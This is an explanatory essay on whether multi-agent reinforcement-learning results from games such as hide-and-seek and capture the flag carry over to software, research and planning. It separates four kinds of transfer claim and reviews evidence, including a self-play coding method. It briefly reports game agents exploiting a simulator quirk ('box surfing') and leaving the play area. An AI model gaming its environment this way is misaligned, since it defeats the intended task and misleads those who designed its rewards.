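# Whether multi-agent results from games carry over to open-ended real-world tasks

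## What the game results are cited for, and the four claims behind "transfer"

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its best-known results come from games. In 2018, a group at DeepMind trained agents that won more often than strong human players at capture the flag in a 3D video game. In 2019, a group at OpenAI trained agents at hide-and-seek that learned to barricade themselves behind boxes without being programmed to. People who write about AI often cite these results as evidence of what groups of AI agents will do in software engineering, scientific research or strategic planning. This step is usually called "transfer", but the word covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one can fail to support another.

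### The vocabulary, in one game

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes an environment, acts in it and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write this total as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The framework is very general, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. It doesn't specify the environment or the form of the agent, so it covers both a player in a video game and a program that edits code. This is probably one reason people are tempted to draw conclusions about such programs from results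 in games.

Hide-and-seek can illustrate the other terms. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. A round lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of them, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gets +1 when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent gets no reward for touching a box, so a hider that builds a shelter shows emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that the designers neither directly rewarded nor programmed.

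The agents learned this through self-play, in which an agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. The hiders and seekers all shared one policy network, but each acted on its own observations. Self-play keeps opponents at about the right level, because beginners play against beginners. It also produces co-adaptation, because several agents learn at once and each one's progress changes the problem for the others. Once hiders can barricade a room, a seeker that only knows how to chase stops winning, even though the rules haven't changed. This sequence of new problems, which no human designs, is called an autocurriculum.

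Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game between the two teams, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners lie, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves seven. But if only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Each therefore has a reason to confess, though both end up worse off than if they had both lied. Work among colleagues is mostly general-sum. For example, two programmers who each skip the tests to finish sooner can both spend the following month fixing bugs.

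Most of the agents that people now want to draw conclusions about are language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) connected to tools. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, for instance, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a language model a command line and an editor inside an isolated copy of a software project. The agent observes the text these tools return and acts by issuing commands and making edits.

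### Why the games seemed to promise more than games

The term autocurriculum comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a position paper by DeepMind researchers (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). It begins with a person playing Go alone, placing black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, the same board has kept people busy for millennia. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a learner in a fixed environment becomes only as clever as that environment demands. Researchers can keep supplying new environments, but somebody has to design each one, a bottleneck the paper calls the "problem problem".

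Leibo and colleagues' solution is to let the learners be one another's environment. A player has to choose a strategy and also learn how to carry it out in elementary moves. When the opponent changes strategy, the best reply changes too, and the player must learn to carry out something new, which in turn changes the opponent's problem. The learner therefore meets unfamiliar situations just by pursuing reward while other players change their strategies, without setting out to explore ("exploration by exploitation"). Cooperation can create the same pressure. A community that shares a pasture will ruin it if everyone grazes too many animals. A rule with penalties helps, but then somebody has to take on the burden of enforcing it, and everyone would rather somebody else did. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such chains, in which each solution creates a new problem, drove innovation in evolution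 and in human history, and that among humans they may go on accumulating indefinitely.

The idea that social interaction could drive innovation without limit comes from Leibo and colleagues, who put it forward as a hypothesis. They acknowledge its weak point, which is that an autocurriculum can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, and nothing accumulates. They think self-play in Go and chess kept producing new ideas, but they answer "Perhaps not" to whether autocurricula in general will produce enough variety, and they look to humans' long cultural memory for a way to break the cycle.

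Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), again including Leibo, were more definite in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. As players improve at a two-player zero-sum game, the policies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and new experience runs out. Multi-agent algorithms, they wrote, "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning innovation that builds on earlier innovation. The theory therefore gives a reason to look for open-ended growth but doesn't guarantee it, and much depends on the particular game.

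The researchers who ran the game experiments had similar hopes. Baker and colleagues wrote that results like theirs inspire confidence that autocurricula in richer, physically grounded settings could eventually give agents "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills". Announcing the work, OpenAI said it expected that co-adaptation "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Both hopes went beyond the existing hide-and-seek game, where Baker and colleagues concede that the available strategies are bounded and that the agents had probably found them all. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) motivated their capture-the-flag work, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, by noting that the real world contains many agents, each of which learns and acts independently.

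Later writers tend to cite the game results together. *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graepel, 2020), a talk abstract by a co-author of both the position paper and the capture-the-flag paper, lists capture the flag and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of Go, chess and shogi, as case studies of autocurricula. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) cites the video game Dota 2, capture the flag and hide-and-seek to show that autocurricula lie behind some of the most advanced AI so far. These citations are reasonable, but every result is a success inside a game, and a reader who wants to apply them to an office or a laboratory still has to say what is supposed to transfer.

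### Four claims

The skill claim is that the agents' abilities transfer, so that agents trained in games do better at other tasks. In software engineering, this would mean that a language model fixes more bugs after playing many games against copies of itself than it would have without them. Testing the claim requires a matched control, a comparison condition with the same model and the same budget that lacks only the ingredient under test. If the control fixes just as many bugs, the claim fails for that game and that model. Without the control, a higher score means little, because a quite different kind of further training might also have produced it.

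Baker and colleagues hoped that a skill claim would hold, and they tested a modest version of it on five other tasks in the same simulated world, with mixed results. Nobody can test their agents on software, because the hide-and-seek policy takes in positions, velocities and sizes, and outputs only pushes, turns, grabs and locks, so it cannot read code. Any skill claim about software has to concern an agent that can, which in practice means a language model trained on games.

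The method claim is that the training recipe used in games also works when run on the real task. Nothing that an agent learned in a game needs to carry over. In software, this would mean that a language model that plants bugs in real code and learns from repairing them becomes a better programmer than the same model trained for as long on a fixed stock of bugs. A failure to improve would count against the claim. So would equal improvement on the fixed stock, since training against a changing opponent would then have added nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues made a general method claim when they wrote that their framework assumes very little about the structure of the game and should therefore apply to "a wide variety of multi-agent systems".

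The dynamics claim is that group behaviour seen in games also arises in real tasks. Someone who warns that AI agents in the economy will end up in arms races, because agents in games did, is usually relying on this claim rather than either of the previous two. In software engineering, the claim would be that coding agents on a shared project will divide the work among themselves without being told to. If the agents had every opportunity to specialise and plenty of time, but all kept doing the same jobs, that would count against the claim. So would a division of labour that disappeared once the instructions stopped assigning roles, because the designers would then have produced it. The claim does not cover quality, since agents could divide their labour neatly and still write bad software.

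Anyone making a dynamics claim also needs to specify what adapts. The hide-and-seek agents changed because training altered their policy over hundreds of millions of rounds, whereas a team of coding agents may run for weeks on models that no longer learn. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a slower way such systems could still evolve. Developers, customers and regulators choose which models to use, copy or ban, and these choices work somewhat like natural selection. An arms race driven by purchasing decisions may follow the same pattern as one in a simulator, but it would move at a different speed and people would have many more chances to interrupt it.

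The prediction claim holds that a model's scores or conduct in games forecast its scores or conduct in real tasks. It doesn't require anything to transfer from one to the other. In software, for example, the claim could be that models that bargain well in a negotiation game will also be better at agreeing with another agent on how their two pieces of code should fit together. The claim would be refuted if, across many models, rankings in the game and on the job were barely correlated. Less obviously, it would also fail if the rankings agreed only because some models are more capable at everything, since an ordinary test would then forecast job performance equally well and the game would be unnecessary.

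Work by Wei and colleagues shows that evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for another. They cite AlphaZero's superhuman play as one of the most compelling results of self-play and apply its recipe to real software projects. A single language model plays two roles. In one it explores a project, works out how to run the tests, damages the code and then weakens the tests so that the damage no longer shows. In the other it receives the missing tests as a specification and has to repair the code until they pass. Both roles learn from the result. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose by 10.4 points. If self-play caused all of that gain, which has to be checked against the controls, the result would support the method claim for bug repair. It would not support the skill claim, because the training included no board games or video games.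 Conversely, evidence that agents trained on hide-and-seek can do nothing else would count against the skill claim but would not change the gain in bug repair.

The prediction claim can just as easily be true when the skill claim is false. A generally stronger model may win more games and also write better code, so game results would predict coding ability even if playing the game did not improve it.

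### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended task has no fixed list of moves and no complete automatic score. Hide-and-seek has both such a list and such a score. Repairing a planted bug is closer to open-ended because the number of possible edits is enormous, but tests still determine whether the repair counts.

Maintaining a piece of software over several years is open-ended. The maintainer may repair a module, rewrite it, or persuade users that they don't need it, and code that passes every test may still be hard for the next programmer to understand. Wei and colleagues faced a smaller version of this difficulty and left written bug descriptions out of their training, partly because the quality of free text is hard to judge automatically. A gain on test-scored repairs is therefore evidence about only the most game-like part of the maintainer's job.

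Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give an example from science, the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics. They point out that an algorithm trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the outcome. Physicists also had no list of possible experiments that included this one, and no score that they could have used to predict how much it would matter. An example from planning is a city that has to secure its water supply for thirty years. It can build a reservoir, mend its pipes, raise prices or negotiate with the towns upstream. The results take years to appear and depend partly on the weather, and the city never finds out how the other plans would have turned out.

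Researchers also call systems "open-ended", in a different sense. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) bases a system's open-endedness on whether an observer finds its output both novel and learnable, so the answer can depend on the observer. Baker and colleagues mean something similar by open-ended growth in complexity. A system can surprise its observers for a long time even when its task has four kinds of move and a score at every step, as in hide-and-seek, where the agents found strategies their designers had not foreseen.

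## What the hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag experiments showed

In hide-and-seek, the agents developed a sequence of surprising strategies, each countering the one before it. This sequence is the main finding of Baker and colleagues, and it is probably what most people mean when they say that AI agents draw one another into arms races. Capture the flag is the usual example of teamwork. Both experiments also produced less famous results that bear directly on transfer, including a transfer test with modest gains and a defeat by two human players.

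### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The simulated arena holds three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, and its walls and rooms change from round to round. An agent sees an object only if it has a clear line of sight and the object lies within a 135-degree cone in front of it, though 30 range sensors also measure distances in all directions. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The hiders get a head start, which Baker and colleagues call the preparation phase.

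Baker and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. A second network, used only during training, set the expectation by estimating future reward. This network could see the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agent. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents never got past the third of the six stages with the same amount of computing.

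At first, seekers chase and hiders run away. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learn to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter the seekers cannot enter. After another 75 million rounds, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the shelter.

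Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, but after about 380 million rounds in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because of a quirk in the simulator. An agent can push itself along even when it is not standing on the ground, so if it grabs the box underneath it, the box moves too. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

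The last two stages therefore depended on boxes moving in a way that real boxes cannot. Box surfing is still emergent behaviour and a good example of the pressure that competition creates, but the skill is useless outside this simulator. In other cases, hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes as they went.

### What the sequence depended on

In the default setup, the agents needed 132.3 million rounds, or 31.7 billion steps, over 34 hours of training to reach the ramp defence. (Baker and colleagues give a figure nearer 110 million when they describe the stages.) Each update drew on 64,000 ten-step snippets of play by default. Halving that number barely changed how many rounds the agents needed, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 snippets never converged. All these runs had the same rules and competition, so competition alone was not enough to produce the ramp defence.

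Baker and colleagues also gradually made the arena less varied. With random walls, the agents went through all six stages even when one hider faced one seeker and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. Without walls, mixed teams of one to three reached only four stages, and single players reached two. Most of those single hiders never built a shelter, but ran away and carried boxes as shields. These results show that the arms race did not need teams as long as the arena had walls, and that an apparently minor feature of the source game can determine whether an arms race gets past its early stages.

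Other rule changes had effects that were hard to predict. In one variant, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. In another variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food that kept reappearing in a central area. When the sides of this area were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around it. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Even the people who wrote the rules could not reliably predict which strategy a small change would produce, which is a reason to be cautious about using strategies in a game to predict strategies in an office.

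### How much the hiders gained from working together

The hiders also seemed to divide their work. When building a shelter, they often fetched separate boxes. In a simpler version of the arena, one hider pulled the ramp into a room while another dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. Baker and colleagues' main figures come from the defence against box surfing, in which teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

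Larger teams lock more boxes in total but fewer per hider. A team of two locks 1.25 times as many boxes as a single hider, or about 63% as many per hider. A team of three locks 1.36 times as many, or about 45% as many per hider. The second hider adds a quarter of a single hider's output, and the third adds only about a tenth.

Part of the fall may come from a shortage of boxes, since an arena can hold as few as three. But teams of two often ran out of time before they ran out of boxes, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation for them. The two hiders may have got in each other's way, or one may have been building the shelter while the other locked boxes, which would be real division of labour that wouldn't show in the count. A higher total doesn't prove that the hiders divided the work either, because two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. A better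 test would compare real teams with pairs of hiders that had each learned to play alone.

### The transfer test in the same simulator

Baker and colleagues devised five single-player tasks, with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek, to test whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere. They took the trained policy, reset its last layer and continued training on each task. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained network and with one that had trained in a similar arena without opponents, where it was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward for a situation was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times that situation had already come up.

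| Task | What the agent had to do | Result after hide-and-seek | Effect of reaching later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind walls, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration training | Best at stage one, then worse |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives | Steady improvement; stage six 20% better than stage one |
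| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both | Improvement |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both | Little relation |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as an untrained start, reached slightly more slowly | Little relation |

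For object counting, unlike the other tasks, the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from its memory, so the task tested what the agent already kept track of.

Learning to use boxes and ramps in the game didn't make the agents better at using boxes in general. The shelter task shows this most clearly. Hiders had played hundreds of millions of rounds of a game where shelters won points, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to build a shelter around a cylinder. The last column also shows that on both construction tasks, agents from stage one, who had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages.

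Baker and colleagues suggest this happened because the skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". On this view, a hider's ability to move a box is tied to everything else it does when hiding, so further training cannot easily adapt that ability to a new task. They suspect that the gains on three tasks came from reusing learned features, such as ways of representing where things are, rather than skills. This conjecture fits the improvement on tasks that need memory and navigation. They also hope that agents trained in more varied worlds will develop skills that carry over better.

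The comparison with exploration training is fairer than the one with an untrained network, because it tests whether competition adds anything beyond earlier practice in a similar world. Competition also had the advantage that hiders and seekers learned that boxes mattered without a researcher specifying what was worth exploring. In exploration training, agents moved the boxes a great deal when the bonus counted only box positions, but much less when it counted everything they could observe.

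### Capture the flag and its evolved rewards

In capture the flag, each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by touching the other team's flag and carrying it home, but only if their own team's flag is safe at its base. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg and colleagues used a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena and generated a new map for every match. Their agents saw the game as images of 84 × 84 pixels and chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging.

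In capture the flag, an agent trained by self-play and rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a five-minute match contains 4,500 actions and it is hard to tell from a single result which of them helped. Self-play that used the game's normal points as rewards worked better but levelled off below strong human players. The successful method trained a population of 30 agents in teams of two, mostly with and against others of similar skill, and gave each agent its own rewards.

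The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and each agent had its own table of what each event was worth. If ρₜ is the event at step t and w is the agent's table, the agent learned to increase the expected sum of γᵗw(ρₜ), which is the discounted total from the previous section calculated with the agent's own rewards. A slower process selected tables by how often the agents using them won. Weaker agents copied the policy and table of a stronger agent, with occasional random changes of 20% up or down. Over the course of 450,000 games, roughly four years of continuous play, the weight on picking up the flag fell, while the weight on tagging opponents and the penalty for letting the other side score both doubled.

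In *Capture the Flag*, their announcement for DeepMind, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) say the agents learned from a single signal per match, whether their team won. That is true of the slower learning process, but the agents also received the game's points. Carrying flags and tagging opponents were not emergent in the sense used here, because the game rewarded them directly. Some of the teamwork has a better claim to being emergent. The agents learned to follow teammates and to wait in the enemy base until the flag reappeared, though the game gave no points for either. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Jaderberg and colleagues think it disappeared because the agents had found more complementary ways to cooperate.

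### How the flag agents fared against people

Forty people with experience of such video games played in a tournament on maps that were new to both them and the agents, with teams drawn at random from people and agents. On average, two agents captured 16 more flags per game than two humans. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%. Surveyed players rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates. The agents had never trained with people, so this is good evidence that they could adapt to unfamiliar partners, at least within this game. Later experiments tested game-trained agents with new partners and opponents more systematically.

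However, the tournament forbade the players to talk to one another, which took away one of the main ways people coordinate. In PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech who was not involved, made a related objection. He argued that the agents weren't really collaborating as people do, since each responded only to what it saw in the game. They did keep track of their teammates, and Jaderberg and colleagues found an artificial neuron that was active only when a teammate was carrying the flag. But reacting to a visible teammate doesn't show that an agent can agree on a plan with one who is out of sight.

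In a separate test, two professional games testers could communicate fully and practise against one fixed pair of agents. On maps that changed every game, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3% after twelve hours of practice. On a single complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They studied the routes the agents usually took, drew maps and coordinated their runs to avoid the agents. IEEE Spectrum reported both results when the paper appeared in *Science* in 2019.

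The agents had stopped learning by the time they lost on the fixed map, which matters for any claim about arms races. During training, an opponent that exploited a favourite route would have created pressure to change it. In this test the two policies did not change, so the humans had to find a winning strategy only once. Co-adaptation had produced strong players, but it had not taught them to adapt to two determined opponents after training ended.

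Differences in reaction time and accuracy make it harder to compare the agents with people. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, while humans took 559. The agents hit on 80% of their attempts and humans on 48%. But people saw sharper images, had finer controls, and were much better at long range. When Jaderberg and colleagues made the agents miss as often as humans do, without retraining them, the agents still beat a team of scripted opponents more often than humans did, but their margin in flags was similar to that of humans. This suggests that accuracy accounted for a good part of the agents' lead.

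For the 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late. Against these agents, strong human players won 21% of games, intermediate players won 12%, and the professional testers won 30%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people did, so fast reactions cannot explain all of their success. The result supports the claim that the agents had strategic skill at capture the flag, although matching the delay does not remove other differences between a game controller and a human hand.

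### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) also studied hide-and-seek, but with a pretrained model, which it cites as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One hider played against one seeker, and the hider prepared the arena before the seeker took over. Each saw only first-person images, which a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry, and acted by writing short Python programs.

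Each role kept a "playbook" of short notes that might include code, while the model's parameters stayed the same between games. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker separately reviewed what they had done and seen, and added lessons for the next round. By round 4 the hider was using panels to build a shelter, and by round 10 the seeker was using a ramp to cross walls. In one game a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

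That is at most 20 games for shelters and 50 for ramps, compared with about 25 million and 100 million rounds in the original experiment. Chi and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a direct ratio of learning efficiency, because the 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover everything, while a pretrained model already has general knowledge about tools and space. Their abstract is less careful, describing a substantial gain in learning efficiency and comparing four rounds with millions.

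The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one recorded run with no win rates for hide-and-seek. A reader cannot tell how often the shelters worked or whether another run would go the same way. There was no comparison with a model that played the same number of games without a playbook. The reported strategies stop at ramp use, before the defences and box surfing that made the original sequence striking.

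Chi and colleagues used the same method in four other simulated worlds, where scores generally improved over four rounds. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds. A wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100. Each round was only one game, so some of the improvement could be luck, especially given how much the quarry scores varied.

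### Whether a strategy still counts as emergent if the model has read about it

The original paper, its code and its videos have been public since 2019, and many people have written about the work, so the text used to train GPT-6 Astra very probably included some description of hiders building shelters and seekers using ramps. *AgentGarten* does not check for this. Even without any description of the experiment, the training text would have included stories of people barricading doors and climbing walls.

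Under the definition used here, the shelters can still count as emergent, as long as nobody rewarded or programmed the model to build them. Chi and colleagues say their task files give the goal, the actions and the limits but no solution. They print these files for the other four worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so readers can't check whether its instructions mentioned a ramp or a barricade.

Because the 2019 agents started from a random initialization, the idea of a shelter had to come from the game and the training, so the result was evidence of the power of competition. A pretrained model may already have the idea. If it does, building a shelter shows that the model can turn an idea into physical action from images alone, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that competition produced the idea.

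The delay before the shelters appeared doesn't settle the matter, because a hider might have planned a shelter in its first game and failed to build it until round 4, or it might have thought of one only after losing repeatedly. Chi and colleagues argue that their agents mainly struggled to carry out what they already understood in the abstract, and the seeker that misplaced its ramp fits that account. The programs and playbooks would show when the hider first tried to block an entrance, which could distinguish the two cases.

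A stronger check would change the game so that the published strategies fail and some other strategy works. Changing the rules can do this: in the food-protection variant, hiders trapped the seekers instead of building the expected forts. The 2019 paper already describes that result, so the new variant would have to be unpublished. A language model that kept building forts in it would probably be repeating what it had read. If the model found the new strategy, and found it more often against an opponent that also improved, that would be much better evidence that competition helps. Any language model that plays a well-known game may likewise be repeating published strategies.

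### What the results support under the four claims

Only Baker and colleagues directly tested the skill claim. They found that hide-and-seek gave agents a slight advantage on some other tasks in the same simulator. This result gives no reason to expect gains in software or planning, and the agents had no advantage in building shelters, which is a reason to doubt transfer even to closely related tasks. In capture the flag, agents could handle new maps and new teammates, which rules out simple memorisation, but they were still playing capture the flag. *AgentGarten* did not test transfer between worlds, since each playbook belonged to one world.

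The claim about the method has better support within games. Competition produced complex strategies in two quite different games without a person designing each lesson, and Jaderberg and colleagues also reported early success with other modes of the full Quake III game. But the two experiments used different versions of the method. Hide-and-seek used one shared policy and a plain reward for staying hidden or finding the hiders, whereas capture the flag needed a population and evolved rewards. Anyone applying the method to a real task therefore has to choose a version, and the failed runs suggest that the choice matters a great deal.

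Hide-and-seek is good evidence that agents that keep learning will go on adapting to one another, in an arena with enough walls and objects to allow new strategies. It is much weaker evidence for division of labour. Neither original experiment shows that agents with fixed policies will keep adapting, and the professional testers' success on the fixed map counts against it. *AgentGarten* suggests a way round this, because written notes let an agent change its behaviour while its model stays the same. But a single run that ended with the seekers using ramps does not show that two such agents would keep finding new strategies against each other.

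None of the three experiments tested the prediction claim, which would require scores for many models both in the game and on real work. The closest evidence comes from comparing hide-and-seek agents from different stages. Even within one simulator, an agent's stage predicted how well it would learn to lock a box and find its way back, but was almost no help in predicting how well it would learn to build.

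## Comparing the game with the real task, condition by condition

Knowing that an office differs from a game of hide-and-seek doesn't help anyone decide which game results to distrust. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, make a similar complaint about research in general, writing that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They say that most writing on whether findings hold elsewhere lists threats, meaning things that might go wrong, but rarely states the assumptions under which a finding would carry over.

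A comparison that makes its assumptions explicit starts by identifying the game that produced the result, the real task, and which of the four claims is at issue. The next step is to list the conditions that held in the game and look for evidence that the result depended on them. One then checks whether the real task meets each condition, dividing the task into parts if only some of them do. For every condition that fails, one has to say what could take its place. If nothing could, the game result gives no support for that part of the task.

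Checking whether a result depends on a difference between the game and the real task prevents some false alarms. The hide-and-seek agents all shared one policy, for example, which no group of people does. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own policy, the agents still went through all six stages, though they needed more practice. A difference that looks trivial can matter more. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by its team, could drastically increase the practice the agents needed.

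### Six conditions

The table lists six conditions that held in hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The entries for real tasks are judgements about typical cases, and a particular project may differ.

| Condition | In the two games | Maintaining software | Scientific research | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact automatic reward | Yes | Partly: tests cover some behaviour, but not clarity or usefulness | For some proofs and simulations | No: results come late and depend partly on luck |
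| Cheap resets | Yes | For code, but not for users or live data | For computations, but seldom for laboratory work | No |
| Opposed interests | Yes, between teams | Rarely, except between attackers and defenders | Mixed: rivals also use each other's findings | Mixed: the other parties may be rivals, allies or both |
| Fixed rules and moves | Yes | No: tools and requirements change | No: new instruments allow new experiments | No: other parties can change the rules |
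| Interchangeable agents | Nearly | For copies of one model, but not for mixed teams | Rarely: specialists know different things | No: the parties have different powers and information |
| Unlimited practice | Yes | For short tasks, but not for years of upkeep | Only where a simulation is good enough | No: there are few comparable cases |

Short coding tasks scored by tests are most like the games, and planning is least like them. A missing condition weakens some of the four claims more than others. The method claim requires the reward, the resets and the practice in the target task, because the training happens there. The skill claim requires them only in the game, and its weak point is the transfer from the game to the job. The dynamics claim about arms races depends mostly on opposed interests and on agents that keep adapting. The prediction claim requires none of the six conditions, since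 two sets of scores can be related without them.

The reward is probably the hardest condition to replace. The 2026 survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* found that research on self-play for language models concentrates on areas where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Creative writing and scientific hypotheses have received much less attention, because judging them is subjective and involves several qualities.

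Where no checker exists, researchers have tried substitutes. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model is trained on problems it sets itself. When it cannot easily check the answers, the method rewards the answer that most of its attempts agree on. This works only if the majority is usually right, because a model that keeps making the same mistake will be rewarded for it.

Resets are easier to arrange, at least for work on a computer. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents by self-play in simulators, including one whose tasks span several applications. People do not have to write the tasks, but the method relies on resetting the simulator and comparing the state an agent leaves it in with a reference state. A company can do this with a copy of its customer database, but not with the customers themselves.

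### What opposed interests guarantee

Suppose a hider can go into the left or the right room and a seeker has time to search only one. Each cell gives the hider's payoff first.

| | Seeker searches left | Seeker searches right |
|---|---|---|
| Hider goes left | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Hider goes right | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

A hider who always goes left will lose once the seeker notices. A hider who tosses a coin gets 0 on average, whatever the seeker does. Tossing a coin is minimax play here, because it makes the hider's worst possible average result as good as it can be. If u is the hider's average payoff, π the hider's policy and σ the seeker's, the minimax theorem states that

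max_π min_σ u(π, σ) = min_σ max_π u(π, σ) = v.

The hider can secure at least v against any seeker, and the seeker can hold any hider to at most v. In this game, v is 0.

An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. *Beyond Zero-Sum*, a set of lecture slides by Drabent, lists two helpful properties of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. They all have the same value, and a player loses nothing by using a policy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a policy from another. An agent that has reached equilibrium by playing only copies of itself is therefore also safe against an unfamiliar opponent. Hide-and-seek fits only roughly, because these properties apply to games with one player on each side, while a team of three has three players who see different things.

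Now suppose two programmers are writing parts of a program that have to exchange data, and each must choose format A or format B. Format A is better, but either format is useful only if both programmers choose it.

| | Second programmer uses A | Second programmer uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First programmer uses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First programmer uses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is general-sum and has two equilibria, A and B, in which the programmers agree, but the payoffs differ between them. Agents trained with copies of themselves may settle on either. If an agent from a group that settled on A meets one from a group that settled on B, both get nothing, even though each correctly plays its part of the equilibrium it learned.

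Playing safe doesn't help much either. An agent that chooses A one third of the time gets 2/3 on average with any partner, because 2 × 1/3 equals 1 × 2/3, and no other policy guarantees a higher average. But two such agents get only 2/3 each, less than if they had agreed on the worse format. An agent in a general-sum game can therefore guarantee itself a minimum, but that minimum can be low, and a policy learned through self-play may not even provide it.

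Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs that beat top players, ran into this problem with Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says he started with the minimax approach that had worked in poker, but it failed because Diplomacy players also have to cooperate. He compares this to joining a table where everyone speaks French, where it is better to switch to French than to keep speaking English. He says the minimax policy is "actually not a useful policy anymore" outside two-player zero-sum games.

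*Multi-Agent AI* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture Brown gave at Berkeley, describes another possible goal, which is to respond as well as possible to the population an agent will meet. If 80% of the other programmers use format B, choosing B earns 0.8 on average and choosing A earns 0.4, so a newcomer should choose B even though everyone would be better off if they all used A. Making this choice requires information about the other programmers, which an agent that has played only copies of itself doesn't have.

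### The geometry of strategies

In the same interview, Brown also says that self-play in two-player zero-sum games is guaranteed to converge to minimax play. This holds only for suitable forms of self-play. An agent that learns only to beat its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied how common such cycles are in the games people play and how training can escape them.

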